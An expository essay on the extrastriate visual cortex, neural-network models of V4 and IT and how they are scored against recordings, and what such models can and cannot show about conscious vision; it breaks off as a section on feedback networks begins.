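# Computer models of the extrastriate visual cortex and what they show about consciousness

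## What the extrastriate cortex is and what is meant by consciousness

The extrastriate cortex is the group of brain areas that handle visual signals after the primary visual cortex, V1. They lie next to V1 at the back of the head. Anatomists also call V1 the striate cortex because a section of it looks striped under the microscope, and "extrastriate" means outside the striate cortex. The areas include V2, V3, V4 and V5 (also called MT, for middle temporal area). The inferior temporal cortex, or IT, continues the same pathway further forward, and it is convenient to include it. Neurons in these areas respond to shape, colour, motion and the identity of objects.

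Artificial neural networks now predict much of this activity, and some researchers have proposed that models of the extrastriate cortex are steps towards conscious machines. Evaluating this claim involves three separate questions: whether a model reproduces what the cortex does, whether such activity is enough for conscious vision, and how much of consciousness is visual.

Most knowledge of single neurons in these areas comes from animals. Peelen (2024), in *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience*, traces it back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and monkeys. Later work relied heavily on macaques, whose visual system is similar to that of humans. Evidence from people comes mainly from brain scans, which average over large numbers of neurons, and from patients with brain damage.

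### A red ball, from the eye to the temporal lobe

Suppose a red ball rolls from left to right across a lawn. Light from the ball falls on the retina, whose output cells send signals into the brain. About 90 per cent of these cells connect to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), according to *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026). The LGN is part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes sensory signals on to the cortex. It has three kinds of layers. Magnocellular cells respond to faint contrasts and rapid change but carry little information about colour, parvocellular cells respond to colour and fine detail, and koniocellular cells, a more mixed population, lie between them. Bullier (2001) reported in *Integrated model of visual processing* that magnocellular signals reach V1 about 20 milliseconds before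 parvocellular ones. The cortex therefore receives signals about the ball's movement slightly before signals about its colour.

Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the region of the scene in which a suitable stimulus makes the neuron fire. Researchers measure its size in degrees of visual angle; a thumb's width at arm's length is about two degrees. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* (2021) gives typical sizes for monkeys: 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1 near the centre of gaze, 2 to 10 degrees in V4, and 10 to 30 degrees in IT, where a single field can cover much of both the left and right halves of the scene. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025) reports the same trend in human brain scans, with the smallest fields in V1 and larger ones in higher areas.

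So only a small part of the ball falls within a V1 neuron's field, and the neuron fires when that part contains an edge at a particular tilt. Neurons in V2 also respond to the tilt of an edge, but many of them do so whether the edge is defined by brightness, colour, depth or motion, as *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* (2020) explains. If the ball and the grass were equally bright, the change from green to red would be enough. In V4 many neurons respond to curves, and some of them respond only to a curve of a certain sharpness facing a certain way, such as the upper right of the ball's rim. V4 neurons also respond to colour, texture, brightness, motion and the small differences between the two eyes' images, according to *Mapping curvature domains in human V4* (2025), which calls the area's role "still elusive".

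Neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex respond to large, complex shapes and remain selective for them when an object's size and position change. As a ball rolls, the set of active V1 neurons changes, while an IT neuron that responds to the ball can keep responding.

Motion needs different treatment because a small receptive field gives ambiguous information about it. Through a small window, an edge seems to move only at right angles to itself, whichever way the whole object moves. As the ball rolls to the right, V1 neurons with fields on the upper right of its rim signal movement up and to the right, and those with fields on the lower right signal movement down and to the right. Neurons in V5 respond to the whole pattern's direction. Zavitz, Hagan and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulus Structure Impacts Population Codes for Motion*, describe this as a step from "local" to "global" direction.

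Describing the visual areas as a progression from simple to complex is a useful summary, but the evidence for a strict hierarchy is weaker than textbook diagrams suggest. In *Modeling Extrastriate Areas*, a set of university lectures, Bednar (2015) points to recordings in which the kinds of response to geometric patterns were hard to distinguish between areas. The order of the areas is also uncertain. Anatomists rank them by the layers in which the connecting fibres begin and end, and the data behind the best-known ranking fit some 150,000 different orderings equally well, as Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) recount in *Anatomy of hierarchy*. The areas also do not become active one after another. Early rankings put V5 near the top, yet Bullier found that it responds at practically the same time as V1 and V2. Signals from V1 reach V5 as quickly as they reach V2, although V5 is farther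 away.

### Two streams and the connections running backwards

Beyond V1 and V2, the main pathways divide into a ventral stream, which runs down through V4 to IT in the temporal lobe, and a dorsal stream, which runs up through areas including V5 to the parietal lobe. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* (Freud, Behrmann and Snow, 2020) describes two influential accounts of this division. In the older account, Mortimer Mishkin and Leslie Ungerleider proposed that the ventral stream processes what an object is and the dorsal stream processes where it is. About a decade later, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the ventral stream is for perceiving and the dorsal stream is for guiding action. They drew on evidence from a patient who could grasp objects accurately but could not perceive them. On their account, a person would use the ventral stream to recognise the ball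 and the dorsal stream to catch it.

The ventral and dorsal streams are good names for two bundles of connections but a poor guide to which processing is conscious. Freud and colleagues collected evidence against the idea, suggested by the second account, that conscious sight belongs to the ventral stream and dorsal processing is unconscious. When experimenters temporarily silenced part of the dorsal pathway in monkeys, the animals became worse at perceiving three-dimensional shape. Some patients with extensive ventral damage could still work out an object's three-dimensional structure. Shape signals in the dorsal stream can also arise earlier than those in the ventral stream, so they are unlikely to be just copies of ventral signals. Other researchers argue for a third, lateral pathway running through V5, which they link to the perception of moving bodies and faces; *From Multimodal Sensorimotor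 Integration to Semantic Networks* (2025) reviews that proposal.

Signals also travel backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. Markov and colleagues mapped both directions by injecting dyes into the visual areas of macaques. The dyes travel from the ends of nerve fibres back to the cell bodies, so the researchers could count coloured cells to find out which areas send fibres to the injected spot, and how many. Backward pathways were more numerous than forward ones and spanned more levels of the hierarchy, though the forward pathways were individually stronger. Many researchers think that forward signals give a neuron its basic selectivity and that backward signals adjust its response.

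A cluttered scene best illustrates why the adjustment might matter. Suppose the ball rolls behind a fence. V1 has the fine detail needed to place each edge, but which edges belong together depends on the wider scene. Sideways fibres within V1 help little because, by Bullier's estimate, those of a neuron at the centre of gaze reach only about 0.6 degrees across the visual field, and they conduct at roughly a third of a metre per second. Neurons in V5 cover far more of the scene, and backward fibres are about ten times as fast, with a delay of only one or two milliseconds between V2 and V1. Bullier therefore proposed that V1 and V2 act as "active blackboards", on which results from higher areas modify the detailed picture while the response is still under way. In support, he described a brain-scanning experiment in which discs, each with a slice missing, rotated so that their gaps lined up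 to suggest a rectangle moving downwards. V1 and V2 were more active than when the same discs turned out of step and no rectangle appeared. Such scans are too slow to show which area responded first, so the argument for a backward signal rests largely on the conduction times.

Some backward connections extend beyond V1 to the LGN. For *Parallel Streams of Direct Corticogeniculate Feedback from Mid-level Extrastriate Cortex* (2024), Adusei, Callaway and colleagues injected the LGN of three macaques with a virus that travels backwards along nerve fibres. They found small numbers of labelled cells in V4, V5 and MST, a motion area beside V5. Extrastriate cortex can therefore influence visual signals before they reach the cortex.

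### Routes that bypass V1

Two smaller routes lead from the eye to the extrastriate cortex without passing through V1. One goes through the LGN, where a minority of cells, mostly koniocellular, send fibres straight to areas such as V5. In macaques, these cells number about a tenth of the V1 neurons that project to V5. The other begins with the 5 to 10 per cent of retinal output cells that connect to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in turning the eyes towards things. From there, signals can pass to the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, and on to extrastriate areas. Either or both routes may explain blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 respond correctly to things they report not seeing. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight* (Kinoshita, Kato and colleagues, 2019) summarises a long dispute about which route matters more.

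An anatomical connection may carry little signal on its own. Katz and colleagues recorded from the superior colliculus of two macaques before and after injecting the LGN with a drug that silences neurons. This left the direct path from the eye to the colliculus intact, but the average response to pictures in 115 collicular neurons fell by 98 per cent, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. The cells could still fire, because bursts linked to eye movements survived. Silencing V1 had a similar effect when the silenced patch fully covered the part of the scene containing the picture. In an intact brain, the colliculus therefore seems to get nearly all its visual drive through V1. The silencing lasted only hours, and long-standing damage may have different effects. Other researchers have recorded visual responses in the colliculus of monkeys that lost V1 long before.

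### What a model of a brain area copies

A computational model of a brain area is a set of equations, usually run as a program, that takes an image or film and produces numbers to compare with data from the real area. It may copy the area's input-output behaviour, its internal activity or its wiring.

An early model called VisNet, by Guy Wallis and Edmund Rolls, shows what copying behaviour involves. Its target was the ability to respond to the same object wherever it appears, as IT neurons do. The model has four layers of units above a fixed stand-in for V1, and Bednar gives the rule by which it learns. Each unit adds up its inputs, every one multiplied by a connection strength, or weight. After each image the weight *w* of input *j* changes by

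Δ*w*ⱼ = α · *ȳ*(*t*) · *x*ⱼ(*t*), where *ȳ*(*t*) = (1 − η) · *y*(*t*) + η · *ȳ*(*t* − 1).

*x*ⱼ is the activity of the input, *y* is the activity of the unit, and α sets the speed of learning. The term *ȳ* is a fading trace of the unit's recent activity, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it fades. Say the ball starts on the left and makes the unit fire strongly, so that the trace is 1. A moment later the ball has moved, different inputs are active, and the unit is silent. With η at 0.8 the trace is still 0.8, so the weights from the new inputs grow. After enough repetitions the unit responds to the ball in both places. The rule relies on the fact that what the eye receives from one moment to the next usually comes from the same object.

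VisNet has the ability it was built to reproduce, but it leaves out the orderly maps of neurons in real visual areas. To test a model that copies internal activity, researchers show the same new images to an animal and to the model, and measure how well the model's units predict the firing of the animal's recorded neurons. Models can also copy wiring. In *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024) traced which V1 neurons send fibres to particular spots in macaque V2, and built their model of V2 receptive fields from those inputs.

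A model that matches the brain in one respect may not match it in another. A program can name a ball correctly without containing anything that behaves like a V4 neuron, and two differently wired circuits can produce the same firing. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) points out that the widely used convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small repeated filters, copy the route from retina through LGN to V1 only loosely and leave out the routes around V1. Activity in visual cortex also depends on more than the image. Peelen notes that attention strengthens responses, that expected stimuli evoke weaker ones, and that some visual areas become active when a person imagines something. A model whose only input is the picture of the ball cannot reproduce these effects.

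### Two meanings of "conscious"

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness in 1995, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) takes the distinction as its starting point. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. For example, the ball's red looks a certain way to the person watching. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the deliberate control of action. The person's perception of the ball's colour meets this definition if they could mention the colour, even if they never do.

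Experimenters can observe access much more directly than phenomenal experience. They ask people what they saw, or have them press a button, and take the response as evidence of what the experience was like. This is usually reasonable with people but much less so with computer models, because a program could display the word "red" and use that information to steer a robot arm, and we still wouldn't know whether anything looked red to it. Theories of consciousness disagree about how closely access and phenomenal experience are linked.

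An explanation of consciousness may address why a state is conscious rather than unconscious, or why a conscious state has one content rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these generic and specific consciousness. Suppose that a certain pattern of firing in V5 determines whether a person sees a ball moving left or right. That would explain specific consciousness in this case, but not why the person consciously sees any motion, since the same information about direction might also be present in V5 without the person being aware of it.

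### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

Claims that a brain area "produces" or "underlies" conscious sight can mean that the area is necessary for it, is sufficient for it, or contributes to it. A campfire illustrates the difference. Oxygen is necessary for the fire but not sufficient, since a heap of cold logs surrounded by oxygen does not burn. Dry logs, air and a flame held to the wood for long enough are together sufficient. A breeze contributes by helping the fire to catch, though it might well have caught without one.

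To test whether a brain area is necessary for some kind of consciousness, researchers remove or silence it and see whether that consciousness disappears. To test whether activity in the area is sufficient, they produce the activity and see whether the experience follows. Both tests give stronger evidence than finding that activity and experience occur together, because the causes and effects of an experience accompany it too. Both have limits. For example, if damage to an area abolishes sight, the area may carry out the relevant process, or it may only supply something the process needs, as blood supplies oxygen to the brain.

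David Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate of consciousness, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that the neural state be sufficient "under conditions C". In experiments on people, those conditions normally include a living, waking brain. If stimulating V5 makes a waking person see motion, the activity in V5 was enough given everything else the brain was doing. It does not follow that the same activity would be an experience of motion in tissue kept alive in a dish, or in a program that contains only a copy of V5.

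A model of V2, V4, V5 and IT could one day name the ball as reliably as a person does, predict the firing of every recorded neuron and include the known connections in both directions. Such a model would show how the cortex processes the ball's shape, colour and motion, but it is not settled whether it would also show anything about conscious sight.

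## Networks trained to recognise objects and the neurons of V4 and IT

It is hard to predict how a neuron in V4 or IT will respond to a photograph, because nobody can say in advance what most of these neurons respond to. Although a formula for detecting edges describes many V1 neurons well, there is no such formula for an IT neuron that fires for some chairs and some faces but not for others. Researchers have made much of the progress since 2014 by training networks to recognise objects and only then comparing the networks' units with neurons.

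### Hierarchies built by hand

In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the Neocognitron, a network for recognising patterns, such as handwritten characters, wherever they appeared in an image. He based it on two kinds of V1 neuron that Hubel and Wiesel had distinguished. Simple cells respond to an edge with a certain tilt in one place, and complex cells respond to such an edge anywhere within a small region. Fukushima alternated layers of units modelled on the two types. A simple-type unit becomes active when the layer below contains a particular arrangement of features, and a complex-type unit when any of several neighbouring simple-type units is active. After a few pairs of layers, the units have large receptive fields and respond to elaborate patterns, as neurons in IT do.

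HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio introduced in 1999, keeps the alternating plan but models recorded neurons more closely. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* describes a version with four layers. Units in the first layer, S1, respond to edges of a particular tilt, place and size, like simple cells in V1. C1 units still respond when an edge's place or size changes somewhat. S2 units respond to part of an image, such as part of a face, at a rough position, and C2 units respond to the same part at any position and size. The output for each image is a list of 1,000 C2 values between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match.

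VisNet has to learn from sequences of images that a ball on the left and a ball on the right are the same object. HMAX has tolerance to changes in position built in, because a C unit takes the largest value among its inputs. If one S2 unit responds to the curve of the ball's edge on the left of the lawn and another to the same curve on the right, a C2 unit connected to both stays active as the ball rolls.

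### Recognition first, neurons afterwards

Hand-built models showed how tolerance to position could arise, but they predicted the responses of individual neurons in V4 and IT poorly. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked instead for a network that could recognise objects as well as people do, then tested it against neural recordings.

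Their test pictures showed 64 computer-rendered objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied in size, position and orientation, and the background scenes were random, so they gave no clue to the object. Two macaques held their gaze still while each of the 5,760 pictures appeared for a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, and an electrode at a single site may pick up several neighbouring neurons. For each site and picture, the researchers averaged the number of spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This average leaves out the later part of the response, for which other researchers have built models with feedback.

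The candidate models were convolutional networks, in which each layer filters its input, sets weak results to zero, combines neighbouring ones and rescales them. Fifty-seven settings determined a network's design, including the number of layers, the size of the receptive fields and the range from which the computer drew the filter weights at random. The researchers began with about 6,000 small networks. They drew a third of the designs at random, found another third by searching for better object recognition, and found the rest by searching for better prediction of IT. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those from the recognition search. The best networks from the recognition search predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting it.

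If the trend continued, improving recognition further would also give a better model of IT. Yamins and colleagues therefore combined small networks into a larger one, using a procedure similar to boosting, in which each new component is chosen mainly to correct the errors of earlier ones. They built the network using a separate set of pictures, with different objects, categories and backgrounds, and no neural data. The resulting network had four layers and 1,250 outputs. On the test pictures, a simple classifier using these outputs was as accurate as one using the IT recordings, which matched human accuracy, even when the objects varied a great deal. HMAX did worse than the V4 recordings, although the researchers had trained it on the test pictures to give it the best chance.

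The network's top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site. Explainable variance is the variation in a site's responses that comes from the pictures and not from noise. This score was nearly double that of the best earlier models, and HMAX did no better than a model of V2. In V4, the layer below the top predicted 51.7 per cent of the explainable variance, more than the network's top or bottom layer and more than the V2 model, which predicted 34.1 per cent.

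This match was an achievement because the researchers had not trained the network to produce it. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any data, but this network's internal workings were already fixed before the researchers used the neural data. They fitted only the final weights that combine the units' outputs into a prediction. The V4 result is especially informative because the search had rewarded the middle layers only for helping the top layer to recognise objects, and V4 neurons themselves barely distinguish between categories.

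Yamins and colleagues tested whether the network predicted IT merely because both separate faces from chairs. They compared the network with a hypothetical observer that knows every picture's category perfectly. This observer predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. They concluded that the need to recognise objects well, combined with a layered architecture, had shaped both the network and the cortex. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, a later study of many training tasks, supports the role of training. In most trained networks, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did, while in an untrained network of the same design both areas matched the same layer.

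The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, and nobody tested what they noticed or recognised, so the scores apply to activity in the cortex, not to conscious sight.

### How to score a model against a neuron

The usual measure is neural predictivity, and the method of Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, is typical. Researchers show the same images to the animal and to the network, and write down each neuron's average response and each unit's activity. They then look for a weighted sum of units that imitates the neuron:

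*ŷ*(*i*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*i*) + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ(*i*)

Here *x*₁(*i*) is the activity of the first unit for image *i*, *ŷ*(*i*) is the predicted response of the neuron, and *b* is a constant. If a network has more units than there are images, ordinary regression could reproduce every response exactly, including the noise. Ridge regression prevents this by choosing the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, λ(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₖ²).

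Kostousov and colleagues fit the weights on four-fifths of the images and predict the responses to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every image has served as a test image. The raw score is the correlation *r* between predicted and recorded responses.

A neuron's response varies even when the same image appears again, so no model can reach a correlation of 1. To estimate how much it varies, researchers split the repetitions of each image into two halves, average each half and correlate the two sets of averages. This gives the neuron's reliability. The corrected score divides the raw correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities, the neuron's and the prediction's, and squares the result:

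predictivity = ( *r* / √(reliability of neuron × reliability of prediction) )² × 100%

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the neuron's reliability is 0.8. The network gives the same output for the same image every time, so the reliability of the prediction is 1. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 1), or about 0.89. Dividing 0.6 by 0.89 gives 0.67, and squaring this gives 0.45, so the model predicts 45 per cent of the explainable variance. Without the correction the figure would be 36 per cent. A perfect model of this neuron would have a raw correlation of 0.89, which is the noise ceiling, and a corrected score of 100 per cent.

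Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 between a network layer and IT, or 77 per cent when squared, far above the figure from Yamins and colleagues. Differences in fitting and noise correction may account for much of the gap. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues created Brain-Score in 2018 to test all models in the same way. Anyone can submit a model to this online leaderboard, which tests it on private data from dozens of experiments (Linsley, Feng and Serre, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, 2025). Some of the tests compare a network's choices with those of people and monkeys. The aim, according to seminar slides from the Swiss university EPFL (2025), is one model that predicts all the data, from V1 to behaviour.

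Brain-Score's standard test for IT uses recordings from 168 sites and 3,200 object images. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. The program runs a regression that first reduces the network's activity to 25 components, then takes the median correlation across sites and divides it by a noise ceiling of 0.82. It does not square the result, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to roughly half of the variance.

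### Better recognition, worse prediction

Linsley and colleagues plotted how well each Brain-Score model predicted IT against its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks must sort into 1,000 categories. Up to about 70 per cent accuracy, models that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, as Yamins and colleagues had found, and the best of them explained about half of the variance. Above that level, the predictions became worse as accuracy rose.

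People submit models to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often with little information about how the models were trained. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with several hundred networks from a public library, using recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes, and found the same reversal. About 30 per cent of the networks reached human accuracy and four exceeded it, yet one of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, the match improved with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, neither size, architecture nor training data explained why some matched IT better than others.

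This may be because the most accurate networks rely on parts of the image that primates largely ignore. To test this, the researchers used ClickMe, an online game they had built in which people highlight the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object. They compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. As accuracy increased, agreement rose at first and then dropped steeply. The network that agreed best, trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images, captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks often relied on background textures or watermarks.

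Both kinds of agreement declined, but this does not prove that one decline caused the other. The proposed remedy provides stronger evidence because it changes the features directly. During ImageNet training, Linsley and colleagues added a penalty for every difference between the network's map and the human one. This "harmonization" significantly improved the prediction of IT, although the networks were not trained on neural data. However, harmonised networks need extra information about how people look at pictures, whereas the 2014 networks matched the cortex after training on recognition alone.

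Linsley and colleagues recommend training networks on the kind of visual experience that animals have. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, using 868 hours of video from cameras worn by children aged from about five months to five years. Their network receives one frame and at most a tenth of a later frame, and learns to fill in the rest of the later frame. Without labels, it learned to judge depth and to separate objects from their surroundings, and its internal activity resembled recorded brain responses. Other networks trained without labels also match the visual system at least as well as networks trained on labelled objects. Training goals other than naming objects can therefore produce units resembling IT neurons, which weakens the claim that recognition in particular shaped the cortex.

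### Predicting the network from the neurons

Neural predictivity measures only how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons in the brain. The regression can ignore any unit that does not help, so a network could score well even if it had many features that the cortex lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, instead predicted each unit of a network from neurons recorded in macaque IT.

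Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and another 300 showing the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The networks predicted the responses of IT neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. When the neurons of two monkeys were compared, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT neurons can predict "common" and the rest "unique". The common units were also better at predicting how people and monkeys behave in recognition tests. The unique units appear to belong to ways of solving the task that the brain does not use.

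Part of this asymmetry may come from sampling. A few hundred recording sites cover only a tiny fraction of IT, so a feature that seems missing may exist in neurons that no electrode reached. Comparing two monkeys controls for this only partly, because both samples come from brains of the same kind.

Kostousov and colleagues showed that training can reduce the asymmetry. They took a network that learns without labels and measured how its activity was spread over independent patterns, or dimensions. If the *i*-th largest dimension accounts for a share of the variance proportional to *i*^(−α), a larger α means that fewer dimensions carry most of the activity. Adding a penalty during training pushed α upwards. The share of the units' variance that 168 IT sites could predict then rose from 12 to 29 per cent, while prediction of the neurons became somewhat worse. To combine the two directions,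 they used

2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse),

which is high only if both scores are high. It rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. The improvement does not necessarily mean that the network became more like the brain. Activity with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from a small number of neurons, whatever those neurons have in common with the network.

### Shared features, and scores that move while the function stays

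If many different networks contain the same features, those features may reflect something about the visual world that a brain would also pick up. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 22,248 photographs of objects to break down the activity of 162 networks into 50 dimensions each. They then measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Volunteers looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension. They could interpret nearly all the widely shared dimensions, which usually grouped images by a concept such as animals or food, but found 78 per cent of the least shared ones uninterpretable.

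Networks with more shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. Within each network, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted IT better than the other half. A network's ImageNet accuracy and number of parameters were almost unrelated to how many of its dimensions were shared. This fits Linsley and colleagues' finding that better recognition no longer brings a better match.

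Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks converge because they all learn from the same visual world. The work of Huang and colleagues points to another possibility, that the usual training methods reach only a narrow selection of the networks that could do the job. They started from a trained network and looked for others that give the same outputs but work differently inside. The difference in output between a changed network and the original is

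*L*(θ) = ½ · average of ‖*f*_θ(*x*) − *f*_θ₀(*x*)‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the original connection weights, θ for the changed ones and *f* for the outputs they give for image *x*. In a large network, many small combinations of weight changes leave *L* almost at zero. The method takes a small step in one of these directions, corrects any drift in the outputs and repeats, choosing steps that increase or decrease some other property. In one experiment the property was similarity to the original network's internal activity. The weights changed by only 1.3 per cent and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the internal activity ended up less like the original than that of any separately trained network in the comparison.

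They then used the method to steer the Brain-Score for IT. Steering moved the score of the highest-ranked network on the neural leaderboard down to 0.618 or up to 0.719, while its top label stayed the same for at least 94 per cent of images. By comparison, the scores of seven different architectures spanned only about 0.075. The range from 0.618 to 0.719 somewhat overstates the effect because it was measured on the images and recording sites used for steering. On new images and sites, the range was 0.039. A smaller network's score varied more, from 0.546 to 0.627, on images not used for steering.

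A difference of a few hundredths on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one architecture or training method is closer to the brain than another. Two networks can also sort photographs almost identically and still differ in how well they match IT, so anyone who treats consciousness as a matter of function and wants to copy that function has to say whether it includes the internal activity or only the outputs.

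The two explanations of convergence are still hard to separate. If the shared features came only from the training method, it would be surprising that they also predict the responses of IT neurons, since the brain presumably learns differently. But Huang and colleagues have shown that a network can recognise objects without those features.

### What a good fit can identify

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues have been prominent critics of inferring that a network works like the brain because it predicts neural responses well. Their central objection is that many properties vary together in the photographs used to test the networks. Animals differ from cars in shape, but also in texture, colour and surroundings, so a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. They argue that, to find out which property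 matters, researchers should vary one at a time and see whether the responses of the model and the brain change in the same way.

Several results support their worry. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared models of V4 on natural-looking and synthetic images. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on the natural-looking images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on the synthetic ones, so a model's good score on familiar images was a poor guide to its score on others. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested whether 12 networks group textures as people do, into categories such as "striped" or "bumpy". A network's Brain-Score had no detectable relation to its success, even though V4 responds to texture. With only 12 networks, the study could have missed a weak relation.

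Very different networks can also fit equally well. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures with brain scans of human IT and found that all of them predicted the data well after training and fitting. Networks can even predict cortical activity without the layered order that seemed to link them with the cortex. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained two kinds of network directly on brain scans of V1 to V4. One predicted all four areas jointly, through a single branch, and the other had a separate branch for each area. Both predicted the activity accurately, but only the single-branch network learned a hierarchy of features. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category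 selectivity* reports that units selective for faces, bodies and places were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions of the brain areas that respond to those categories.

Models with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used scans of eight people who had looked at the same 515 photographs. They identified patterns of activity in each person's visual cortex that recurred reliably when an image was repeated, then measured which of these patterns a model's predictions reproduced. In some cases a trained network and one with random weights had nearly the same accuracy but reproduced different patterns. They used other people's brains as a standard of comparison, to show which patterns human viewers have in common.

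Much of the ambiguity comes from the fitting step, and simulations can measure its effect because the right answer is known. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used each network to generate artificial judgements, as noisy as human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to those. The network that had generated the judgements matched them best in less than 80 per cent of the simulations, even with millions of judgements. Guessing would have identified it in 5 per cent, so the comparison is informative, but it picks the wrong network often enough to matter. A major reason is that fitting reshapes each network's activity, which removes some of the differences between networks. The simulations used judgements, and the results may differ for neural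 recordings.

Modellers have replied that some flexibility is unavoidable because brains differ too. No neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another, so even a second monkey would fail a test that required a one-to-one match. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Yamins, propose finding the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Researchers would then use the same kind of mapping between the model and the brain, in both directions, and a good model would match an animal's brain as well as another animal of the same species does.

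Using recordings from 31 mice and scans of eight people, Thobani and colleagues tested how well several kinds of mapping predicted activity in the same visual area across individuals while keeping different areas distinct. Matching single neurons or small patches of cortex did badly on both measures. Ridge regression did best for the human scans. For the mice, the best method also accounted for the nonlinear way a neuron turns its input into spikes. They conclude that accurate prediction does not conflict with identifying the mechanism.

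The two-way comparison also distinguished models that the standard method could not. When networks were used to predict human brain activity, they scored similarly with or without a rule that places units with similar preferences near each other, as in the cortex. Prediction in the reverse direction, from brain to network, clearly favoured networks with the rule. This result counters the claim that regression can never distinguish between models. On this approach, the asymmetry found by Muzellec and Kar is a reason to improve the test. The objections of Bowers and colleagues still partly stand, because distinguishing V1 from V4, or one network from another, falls short of showing that a network produces its responses by the same steps as the cortex. The comparison also still uses photographs in which many properties vary together.

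Some modellers accept part of the criticism. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks that were trained only on human brain scans and predict responses to new images about as well as the best task-trained networks. The paper acknowledges that many networks can fit such data and that accurate prediction reveals a limited amount, so it uses prediction only to check that the networks are sound before examining what their units respond to.

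Testing models on better-chosen images is a way forward that both sides can accept. An article from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute explains "controversial" stimuli using handwritten digits. People and models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so these cannot show which model is closer to human vision. Researchers can instead design an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. At least one model must then be wrong about human perception, even if both predicted the responses to ordinary pictures well.

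## Networks with feedback and the later part of the neural response

Most of the networks described so far are feedforward, meaning that signals pass once from the first layer to the last and each unit produces a single number for each picture. Showing such a network the same picture of the red ball for longer would not change these numbers. Neurons in IT start to respond within a tenth of a second, and their firing then keeps changing even if the picture and the animal's gaze stay still. Averaging the spikes, as Yamins and colleagues did, hides these changes.

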